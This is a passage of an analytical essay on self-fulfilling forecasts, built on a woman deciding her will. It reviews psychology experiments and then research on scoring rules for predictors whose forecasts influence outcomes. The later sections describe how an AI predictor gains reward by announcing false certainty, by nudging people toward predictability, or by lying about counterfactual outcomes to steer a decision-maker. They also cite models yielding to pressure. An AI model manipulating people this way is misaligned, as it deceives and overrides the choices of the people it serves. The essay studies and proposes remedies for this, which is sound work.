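The figures for accepted reversals may exaggerate the effect, because people had been less confident in the answers whose reversal they accepted. Comparing all the reversed answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the tablet picked at random which to reverse. By that measure, the reversals moved opinions by 12 or 13 points on the 100-point scale after a few minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other.

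Giving reasons made the effect larger. Participants' opinions shifted about ten points further in the next rating when they had accepted a reversed answer and explained it than when they had only acknowledged it. In the second experiment, participants spoke for about a minute and a half on average, and those who accepted a reversal did not shift noticeably more if they talked longer.

Religious opinions can change too. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death. Many participants defended the reversed answers, and the manipulation shifted their later attitudes by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Religious participants were no worse than atheists at noticing the reversals.

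People who raise no objection may still have noticed something. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI-written answers, as AI companies do when they train models on human preferences, and later showed them answers they had rejected as if they had chosen them. Participants did not report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, but 40 per cent of them showed some awareness of what was going on. Trust also affects whether people object. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Ana might question a forecast from a clumsy app that she would accept from her sister.

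These experiments differ from Ana's case because the participants heard a false report of an opinion they had already given. Someone who accepts such a report thinks she has already made up her mind, whereas Ana knows she hasn't. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They asked 145 students about their tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences, then had them explain three answers. One group explained its real answers. Another explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered, and 80 per cent of that group noticed nothing. A third group explained altered answers that it knew were hypothetical.

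A week later, both groups that had explained altered answers had moved towards those answers, and the researchers found no large difference between the groups. The change didn't spread to other questions on the same scale, or to life satisfaction or depression. If this result holds more widely, Ana's sister wouldn't need to deceive her. She could say, "Imagine you've decided to give the money to the charity. Why did you?" and Ana's own explanation might move her, even though she knew she hadn't decided anything.

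### Asking people to predict themselves

Asking people to predict their own behaviour can change it, which psychologists call the self-prophecy effect. In a 1987 experiment, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues asked some undergraduates whether they would vote in a coming election. Those students were much more likely to vote than students who had made no prediction. In *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (1988), Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues then tried the technique on registered voters in Seattle, telephoning them less than 48 hours before an election.

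In *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003) repeated the 1987 experiment with a larger group that better represented American voters, but found no evidence that making a prediction raised turnout. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, callers telephoned registered voters in a New England town and asked only some of them to predict whether they would vote.

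That average may have combined opposite effects. Chandon, Smith and colleagues (2011) report in *When Does the Past Repeat Itself?* that among people who had voted in all five previous elections, turnout was 63 per cent without the question and 56 per cent with it. Among less regular voters, it rose from 34 to 38 per cent. Their explanation is that making a prediction reminds people either of what they usually do or of what they think they should do, depending on how strong their personal standards are.

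In one study, 50 students recorded how long they spent on various activities before and after making a prediction. For reading and watching the news, where the students' personal standards were weaker, predicting made their later habits more like their earlier ones, raising the correlation between the two from 0.38 to 0.74. For exercise, where standards were stronger, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.30. The same pattern appeared among 1,179 members of a fitness club, but the correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.80.

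Asking people to state their intentions or predict their behaviour has a small average effect on what they do, across many behaviours. Wood, Conner, Miles and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with little support for any of four proposed explanations. Wilding, Conner and colleagues, in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, combined 96 studies that also included questions about past behaviour and attitudes, and found an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, which varied with a study's risk of bias. For something that half of people would do anyway, these effects are changes of roughly ten and six percentage points.

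Experiments on self-prophecy also can't show whether opposite forecasts would both come true, because people choose their own predictions and mostly make the same ones. In Chandon and colleagues' student experiment, 94 per cent of those asked about exercise predicted that they would do some. The experiments do suggest that asking Ana at the start what she thinks she will conclude might influence her before she has heard any forecast.

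### Believing that an AI already knows

People may also respond to a prediction they haven't heard. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The contents are already fixed when the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always earns a dollar more than taking only Box B. Someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may still take only Box B, reasoning that only people who do so find $3 in it.

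In the first study, 41 per cent of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 45 per cent for people who only read about the AI, 42 per cent for people who had chatted with it, and 15.3 per cent for people given a random device. No AI predicted anything in any of the studies. The researchers told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy, but participants guessed that it would be right about 62 per cent of the time.

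Naito and Shirado report that leaving behind the dollar in Box A reduced earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent, depending on what Box B held. Across the two studies, 42.9 per cent of participants in the AI groups left the dollar. If Box B held $3, they gave up $1 of a possible $4, an average loss of 10.7 per cent across everyone in those groups. If Box B was empty, they gave up the only dollar available, and the average loss was 42.9 per cent. The AI doesn't account for all of this loss, because some people also left the dollar when a random device had filled Box B.

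In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For half of them it always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted that they would take both boxes. By the fifth round, about half of the first group took only Box B, compared with 30.6 per cent of the second. The predictions never changed, but their accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds.

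In the second group, Box B was always empty, so people who took it alone earned nothing and had a good reason to switch. That is a simpler explanation for why two opposite forecasts both seemed to start coming true.

The study also gives only limited evidence that people keep trusting an AI after its predictions fail. The 30.6 per cent is twice the 15.3 per cent who took only Box B with a random device in the second study, and Naito and Shirado conclude that the effect persisted after five failed predictions in a row. But the prediction of "both boxes" was wrong only for people who took Box B alone. The people in the random groups had also made only one choice, in a separate study.

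Some participants took only Box B to defy the AI rather than defer to it, because they expected it to predict they would be cautious. Predictions by human experts also affected choices. When 303 people considered imaginary decisions, such as whether to attend a job interview, 10.6 per cent gave up the extra option with no prediction, 26.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 36.6 per cent with a human expert's.

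### Hearing the prediction first

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) ran what is probably the nearest direct test of announcing a prediction, reported in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*. They gave 754 people in Britain and the United States 200 points, worth £2, and let them share any amount with a stranger. A program trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used facts such as age, income and religion to predict whether each person would give 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or more. It was right about 62 per cent of the time. One group heard the prediction before deciding and another did not. In a third group, whether people heard it depended on whether someone who had tried the program found it helpful enough to share.

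Hearing the prediction did not significantly change how often people gave an amount outside the predicted range, although they tended to give slightly less. However, people who score high on reactance, an urge to reassert one's freedom when it seems threatened, moved out of the predicted range by giving less.

This result suggests that announcing a prediction doesn't change most people's decisions much, but the experiment could easily have missed a larger effect. Everyone heard the program's real prediction, and nobody heard the opposite one. About 70 per cent of the earlier decisions also fell in the middle range, so many participants probably heard a forecast of what they would have done anyway. Sessions took about ten minutes, and participants could give away at most £2.

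In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) did find that people moved towards a prediction, even when it was badly wrong. They studied people who learn that someone else has used a score to make a decision about them. Their example is a new employee who learns that her manager hired her despite an algorithm's forecast that she would perform poorly. The score may become her starting point for judging what counts as normal effort, and it gives her an excuse to think that nobody expects much of her. Gorny and colleagues' participants had no such excuse, because the stranger who received the money hadn't relied on the prediction, and this may explain why the two experiments had different results. In Ana's case, it matters whether her son has heard the forecast too.

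Withholding a forecast may also change what a person decides. Gorny and colleagues found the largest drop in giving among people who knew that someone had decided not to show them their prediction. Naito and Shirado's participants changed their choices because they believed that a prediction existed, even though they didn't know what it was. So Ana may reach a different conclusion if she knows her sister is withholding a forecast than if nobody had made one.

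### Resistance to being predictable

Some people react to a prediction by making it false. Gorny and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and others in which people chose between pairs of card designs, then heard that a personality test had predicted their next choices. They went against the prediction more often when the researchers described it as moderately or highly accurate than when they described it as inaccurate. A very good predictor could therefore become less accurate once people know its reputation, because some would defy it.

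INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes a study in which customers who believed that a company could predict their choices from past patterns moved away from their favourite option. Advice can have a similar effect. In four studies in *Reactance to Recommendations*, people who received unsolicited advice that contradicted their first impressions sometimes deliberately did the opposite. Whichever of two views such a person is told they will endorse, they may then endorse the other.

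How people respond also depends on what they think the predictor wants. *Can companies really predict what we like online?* (2010) summarises two experiments that Ybarra, Sanchez-Burks and Garcia ran with about 200 students. In competitive settings, the students became evasive and were more likely to say they had no particular preferences. The researchers argue that people mind prediction less when they are cooperating. Ana might therefore follow her sister's forecast but defy the same forecast from the charity's fundraising department.

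### Would more thought weaken the effect?

The experiments show that quick judgments can change when people hear a claim about their opinions, and sometimes when they merely believe that a prediction exists. The experiments leave open whether conclusions people reach after weeks of thought would change too.

Some evidence suggests the effects may be smaller. Strandberg and colleagues' participants had moved partway back to their original views within a week, and the researchers cite an earlier experiment with faces in which the shift had disappeared by then. Participants were more likely to correct a reversed answer if they had been confident of the original or did well on a short test of careful reasoning. The researchers also cite a long-term study in which party loyalties stayed the same for almost four decades. An opinion that Ana has examined for months may be more like those loyalties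 than like a first reaction to a school funding policy.

Thinking about a forecast might instead strengthen its influence, since explaining a false answer changed people's views more than simply acknowledging it. But those participants spent a minute or two defending one side, with no reason to look for arguments against it and nobody offering them any. Someone who reflects properly would hear both sides, and no experiment described here shows whether that would undo the forecast's effect or only give her better reasons for whichever conclusion she heard first.

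### A direct test

A will-writing service could be a suitable setting, since its clients face a real decision and often take weeks over it. Researchers would need two honest but conflicting forecasts for each participant, so that nobody has to hear an invented one. These could come from two programs, one using data about similar people and the other using the client's own letters and past donations. The researchers would include only clients for whom one program predicts a large gift to charity and the other doesn't. These clients are probably harder to predict than most, so the results might not apply to people with settled views.

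The researchers would then randomly assign the clients to four groups. One would hear a forecast of "charity", another would hear a forecast of "family", a third would know that a forecast existed but not hear it, and the fourth would not know about a forecast. The researchers would not ask clients to predict their own decisions at the start. Over the next six weeks, every client would read the same arguments for each side, speak to someone from the charity and talk to their family. The researchers would record the will each client signed and ask about it again three months later. Finally, they would explain how they had chosen the forecast and ask whether the client still stood by the decision.

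Suppose about half the clients would choose the charity, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need about 390 people in each of the four groups, or 1,560 in total. If one client in five dropped out, the researchers would have to start with about 1,950. Detecting a difference of five points would take roughly four times as many people.

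Even a large difference wouldn't prove that anyone had more than one self-consistent forecast. If everyone's response were f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, the "charity" and "family" groups would end up 90 points apart, yet 0.5 would be the only self-consistent forecast. A second experiment would therefore have to announce probabilities in between, such as 40 and 60 per cent, and look for a range where the likelihood of giving rises faster than the forecast. If people who heard 60 per cent were 30 points more likely to give than people who heard 40 per cent, at least some of them must have responded steeply enough to make several self-consistent forecasts possible. Distinguishing a 30-point rise from a 20-point one would again take nearly 400 people in each group.

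Researchers could test how different forecasts affect a single language model, because they can return it to the same starting point before each one. Wu did something similar by telling 15 models, since surpassed by newer ones, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time. When Wu instead described their choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, the typical model gave in about 91 per cent of the time. Giving one model different forecasts could show whether it has two self-consistent conclusions, but it wouldn't show how often people do.

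## Who chooses among the self-consistent conclusions

If Ana has several self-consistent conclusions, her sister can consider which one to announce. If an AI model makes the prediction instead, its developers may never consider that question, and its training will then determine whether Ana hears 0.1, 0.9 or something else.

### What a scoring rule rewards

Developers can train a forecaster by scoring each report once they know the outcome. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only an honest report gets the best expected score, as long as the report can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues studied what these rules reward when the report can affect the outcome. One of their examples is the quadratic rule, where the score is twice the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. If the predictor says 0.9,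 that sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The predictor scores 1.8 − 0.82 = 0.98 if Ana endorses the bequest and 0.2 − 0.82 = −0.62 if she doesn't. Given that prediction, her chance of endorsing it is 0.9, so the expected score is 0.82.

An honest report of 0.1 also scores 0.82, but one of 0.6 scores only 0.52, because Ana is harder to predict when she stays undecided. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others scores less than at least one of them. The best-scoring fixed point is therefore at one end of the set.

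Neither honest report earns the most, however.

| Announced probability | Ana's resulting probability | Expected score | Expected score with a bonus of 0.1 if the family inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 | 0.930 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 | 0.936 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 | 0.910 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 | 0.560 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.830 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 | 0.897 |

If a predictor announces that Ana is certain to give, her probability of giving becomes 0.946, so the prediction is wrong. It still scores higher than an honest prediction would. The expected score is a measure of how predictable Ana has become, minus twice the square of the error. Moving the announcement from 0.9 to 1 raises that measure from 0.82 to 0.898, and the error subtracts only 0.006.

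Small exaggerations raise the score for the same reason. If the predictor raises an honest 0.9 to 0.91, Ana's probability rises to about 0.906. The extra predictability adds about 0.01 to the score, while the error lowers it by about 0.00003. The gain is roughly proportional to the exaggeration and the loss to its square, so a small enough exaggeration raises the score unless the gain is exactly zero. Under the quadratic rule, the gain is zero if the fixed point is 0.5 or if the forecast has no influence there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1 when the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions.

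This can happen even when there is only one fixed point. In the version of the example where a forecast of p gives Ana a 0.015 + 0.9p chance of giving, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.15. An honest predictor announces 0.15 and scores 0.745. A predictor that announces zero scores 0.97 and leaves her with a 1.5 per cent chance of giving. Sharadin objected to this kind of predictor, one that gains by changing someone's preferences.

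Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error in the best report as small as its designer likes. But the rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours the fixed point at one end. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

A designer can also favour one outcome while keeping the rule proper. The rule in the last column of the table adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the family inherits. If forecasts had no influence, the predictor would be equally likely to receive the bonus whatever it reported, so the bonus wouldn't change its best report. A developer who tested the rule on weather forecasts would therefore find nothing wrong with it. But Ana's decision depends on the forecast, so the bonus moves the best report from 1 to about 0.03, and her chance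 of giving falls from about 95 per cent to 8 per cent.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that ordinary scoring rules don't always reward correct forecasts when those forecasts affect their outcomes. One of their remedies penalises only the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces. All three of Ana's self-consistent forecasts have a gap of zero, so this remedy gives the predictor no reason to choose one over another.

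Nobody can observe a probability directly, so this method needs at least two outcomes from the same announcement. Suppose the predictor tells two people exactly like Ana that their chance of giving is 0.9. Under one version of the method, the penalty is 0.01 if both give, −0.09 if only one does and 0.81 if neither does. The penalty averages zero when each has a 0.9 chance of giving. Announcing certainty now brings an average penalty of 0.003. But the scorer would have to find other people who respond exactly as Ana does, and a predictor with no stake in the choice among 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 must still announce one of them.

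### Predictors that ignore their own influence

Developers could instead train a predictor to correct its forecast to match Ana's response, without rewarding it for changing that response. This training gives a predictor at 0.9 no incentive to move to 0.91, because it doesn't reward the extra predictability that the higher announcement would bring.

Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model might learn to work like this from historical data, since its forecasts can't alter the past. Which fixed point it reports still depends on its starting point, which can depend on the training data. An app trained on the wills of people with young children might start Ana at 0.5 and end at 0.1, while one trained on data from a university's regular donors might start at 0.7 and end at 0.9, though neither company meant to influence her.

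The incentive to influence people can also return unnoticed. Treutlein and Hudson note that developers may try many training methods and keep the one with the best total score. That search can favour methods that make outcomes easier to predict, even if no single training step rewarded doing so. A model that tries out announcements and learns how each one scores will also learn that certainty scores 0.892. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds economic competition as a possible cause. An app that makes its users more predictable can advertise a better accuracy record.

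### Leaving the choice to the designer

One argument for letting designers choose deliberately is that they already influence the choice through the scoring rule, the training data and the starting point. They could then publish one rule for everyone before finding out whom it favours, and take responsibility for the results.

Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers of a superintelligent AI "may have a huge impact" on humanity's future, even if they base the AI on everyone's wishes. He adds that a bird chirping outside their window might too. Leaving everything to humanity would not free the programmers from choosing, because "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, his young AI would stop and might call a programmer, which would return the problem to the programmers.

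He answers that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else and should confine themselves to technical choices, such as a mathematical viewpoint or a training method. That would keep party politics out of the code, but it is less reassuring in Ana's case. The choice between the nearest stable fixed point and the one with the widest basin of attraction determines whether she ends up at 0.9 or 0.1, even though it looks purely technical.

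The main difficulty is that designers have no authority over Ana's will, and their choice may also affect many other people. If 10,000 clients of a will-writing app responded exactly as Ana does, about 9,000 would give to charity after an announcement of 0.9, and about 1,000 after an announcement of 0.1. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes a related danger, "equilibrium selection risk", in which an AI system can tip a society into a worse equilibrium even if it is perfectly aligned and none of its individual actions is misaligned. Early deployment decisions can then have permanent effects, although people make them when the consequences are hardest to foresee. The app's makers could later change their rule, but that might not help a charity that had already closed.

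### Ana now and Ana later

The estate is Ana's, and the present Ana can answer questions, unlike an imagined wiser Ana. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend usually shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky doesn't apply this to a powerful AI. He thinks an AI that warned Fred about a dangerous wish and then granted it anyway wouldn't be helping him.

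But Ana is reflecting because she doesn't trust her present opinion. If that opinion were good enough to choose between two reflective conclusions, her sister could ask for it instead of making a prediction.

Her preference may also change before she signs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Each request expressed what she wanted at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

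Ana could veto conclusions instead of choosing one. If she vetoed both 0.1 and 0.9, her sister could only answer 0.6 or say nothing. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome an AI had extrapolated and answer only yes or no. But he also asks whether people in the past should be able to veto the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage, but that would have been a poor reason to prevent it. Ana's dismay at a possible conclusion might be a warning, or it might be a prejudice that reflection would remove.

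A more reflective Ana has the authority that the present Ana lacks, but there are two possible versions of her. One might conclude A, the will favouring the charity, and the other B, the will favouring the family. Each approves of her own conclusion, so Ana's sister could ask each to rate the other's will as well.

| | Will A, favouring the charity | Will B, favouring the family |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the Ana who concludes A | 1 | 0.7 |
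| Rating by the Ana who concludes B | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Lowest rating | 0.2 | 0.7 |

B has the higher total rating and the higher minimum rating. It seems the safer choice if Ana's sister can make only one will on her behalf, because the Ana who concludes A could be quite happy with B, while the Ana who concludes B would hate A.

The result depends on comparing ratings made by two different selves. Adding the ratings assumes that a difference of 0.1 means as much to one self as to the other. If the first Ana's ratings should count three times as much, A wins by 3.2 to 3.1. Comparing the lowest ratings assumes that a given number represents the same level of satisfaction for both. If the first Ana rates too generously, and her ratings should be 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.7, B's lowest rating falls to 0.1 while A's stays at 0.2, so A wins. If each self had to give her favourite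 will 1 and the other 0, the two wills would tie.

The two Anas may be roughly comparable, because they share a childhood and most of their memories and may use words such as "dreadful" in much the same way. But the method also favors intolerance. The Ana who concludes B wins because she rates the alternative so low, and some people become intolerant by thinking less carefully about the other side. A predictor could make B more likely to win by giving her reasons to despise the charity as well as reasons to help her family.

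### Other people and the lottery

Ana's children and the patients the charity might treat will live with the result, and Ana won't. If she would wholeheartedly endorse either version of her will, letting their needs break the tie takes little away from her. Breaking the tie this way could also draw on facts that the response curve leaves out, such as her son's debts or the charity's shortage of money.

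But this changes the question from what Ana would endorse to which of two endorsements would do more good. It also gives her relatives and the charity a reason to claim that she has two conclusions when she may have only one. Someone also has to decide who gets a say. A clinic's future patients could outvote two children if every affected person has an equal say, but the children will win if only people close to Ana have one.

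Yudkowsky chose to start from humanity's combined wishes rather than a separate AI process for each individual. He argued that a collective process could later decide to give people individual control, but separate processes could never revise the programmers' rules for how those processes interact. He recognised the danger of majority tyranny and left open how far other people's wishes should limit an individual's. His argument is about the starting design of a superintelligence, so it doesn't obviously give the charity's patients a claim on one woman's savings.

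A lottery would keep everybody's interests out of the choice. Yudkowsky half-jokingly offers to roll thirteen dice to set the random numbers for his AI. Ana's sister could toss a coin to choose between the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9, which would treat the two reflective Anas equally. She could also weight the draw so that Ana's overall chance of endorsing the bequest stays at 0.55, as it would be if Ana were told nothing. To do this, she would give 0.9 a 9/16 chance of being drawn and 0.1 a 7/16 chance. Whichever forecast Ana hears would be accurate.

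That is an advantage over the other methods, but the lottery still depends on that standard because its weights come from her unannounced conclusion. Her sister also has to decide whether to include 0.6. A larger problem is that Ana may stop deferring to the forecast if she knows it was drawn by lottery, and then neither number would necessarily come true. The lottery may therefore work only if her sister hides it, which would mislead Ana about why she is hearing that number.

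### Two predictors competing for accuracy

Competition could remove the predictor's stake in the outcome. Suppose Ana's sister asks an AI model what would happen after each announcement she might make, and wants to leave Ana as undecided as possible. Honest answers would lead her to announce 0.6. Suppose also that there is only one model, and it is scored only on its prediction about the announcement she actually makes. Its expected score would be 0.52 if it answered honestly. If it falsely answers that announcing 0.6 would make Ana 95 per cent likely to give, her sister will choose 0.1 or 0.9 instead, and the model's expected score will be 0.82. Nobody will discover the false answer, because she never announces 0.6.

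Hudson proposes asking two predictors and giving each its own score minus the other's. When both are equally accurate, each gets zero whichever announcement the sister makes, so neither gains by steering her towards one whose outcome is easy to predict. In one version, she uses whichever prediction she likes better for each announcement. If one model lies about what would happen if she announced 0.6 and the other is honest, she uses the honest prediction and announces 0.6. The lying model scores 0.275 and the honest one 0.52, so the lying model gets −0.245 after the subtraction.

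Hudson proves that when at least two predictors compete in this way, the person asking gets her most preferred option in every equilibrium, along with honest predictions about it. Hudson also tested the idea on small simulated problems with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in competition were more accurate across all the actions than models trained alone, and they led to better results for the simulated decision-maker. Competitive training could also remove manipulation a model had already learned.

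The proof assumes that the predictors have the same information. If Ana's sister consults one model that was given Ana's letters and another that wasn't, the better-informed model may gain by steering the sister towards whichever announcement the other has the least information about. In Hudson's experiments, giving two models different information didn't produce dishonesty, but the differences were small.

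Competition doesn't end the regress about who chooses the chooser. Hudson's method requires a decision-maker with complete preferences, meaning she can rank any two possible results. If Ana's sister has such preferences, she chooses for Ana, and we can still ask why the choice should be hers. If Ana is the decision-maker, she doesn't yet have the ranking the method needs, because she is still deciding between the charity and her family.

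### Showing Ana more than one conclusion

Her sister could instead show Ana both conclusions and the reasons for each, perhaps in two letters, one written as the Ana who gave the money away and one as the Ana who left it to her family. Ana could then judge the reasons for herself, and her sister would not be presenting one possible conclusion as the only one.

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested something close to this on 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each participant named a real decision they hadn't settled, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school, and said which option they leaned towards. Most then spent at least seven minutes talking to simulations of themselves 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their voice. Each simulation had taken one of the options and described how well life had gone. A control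 group thought about the decision as they usually would.

People who met only one future self tended to move towards its choice, though the evidence for this was weak. When that self had taken the first option, 18.4 per cent moved towards it, compared with 8.1 per cent of the control group. Of those who met both future selves, 34.2 per cent switched, in both directions, compared with 10.8 per cent of the control group. Of those who also met a third self, who had taken an option suggested by the AI, 20 per cent chose that option, while 2.7 per cent of the control group chose something other than their original two.

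Showing both sides therefore seems to avoid pushing everyone the same way, but it still changes some people's minds. Some of the extra switching may have come from spending longer on the decision, because the control group could move on whenever they liked. The groups had only 37 to 40 people each, and people who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through. The simulations also didn't forecast what participants would conclude, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of two self-consistent forecasts would cancel out.

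The result for the third option shows how much Ana's conclusion depends on who writes the list. If her sister added a letter from an Ana who left everything to her old university, Ana might take up an idea she had never considered. That could be a welcome discovery or her sister's influence. Her sister could reduce this influence by letting Ana choose which letter to read first, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did, and by asking a supporter of each option to check that its letter is fair.

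Showing Ana both conclusions ends the regress about the verdict, because she makes the final choice. Somebody still has to decide which conclusions and reasons to show her, so the regress about that decision remains. Her choice also needn't match any of her sister's initial forecasts.

### Choosing a rule in advance

Ana could also tell her sister beforehand how to pick an announcement. Her sister could explain the selection rules using invented people, so that Ana doesn't know which rule would favour the charity in her own case. Ana can then compare the aims behind the rules, whereas if she knew where each rule led, choosing a rule would amount to choosing a will. Her options should include a lottery and hearing no forecast.

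This instruction gives her sister permission that neither the app's designer nor an imagined wiser Ana could give. If Ana later objects to hearing 0.9, her sister can point to the instruction. But Ana's consent to the rule doesn't show that 0.9 represents her values better than 0.1. Similarly, a power of attorney would let someone act for Ana without making all their judgments correct.

Telling Ana about the rule may also change how she responds. She might take "You'll very probably give" as a discovery about herself, but shrug if told "your rule picked this from several forecasts that would all have come true." Her sister would need to predict Ana's response to the whole message, including the explanation. If the explanation changes the curve, her sister has to find the self-consistent forecasts again before applying the rule.

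Ana chooses the rule before she has reflected, so anyone can still ask whether a wiser Ana would have picked the same one. Choosing in advance stops the regress in practice, because it gives her sister an instruction to follow, but it doesn't answer that question. They should also agree on whether Ana can withdraw the instruction. If she can't, her earlier self controls her later one, as the first Alice wanted. If she can, her sister should ask her again before announcing a forecast, because Ana can't unhear it.
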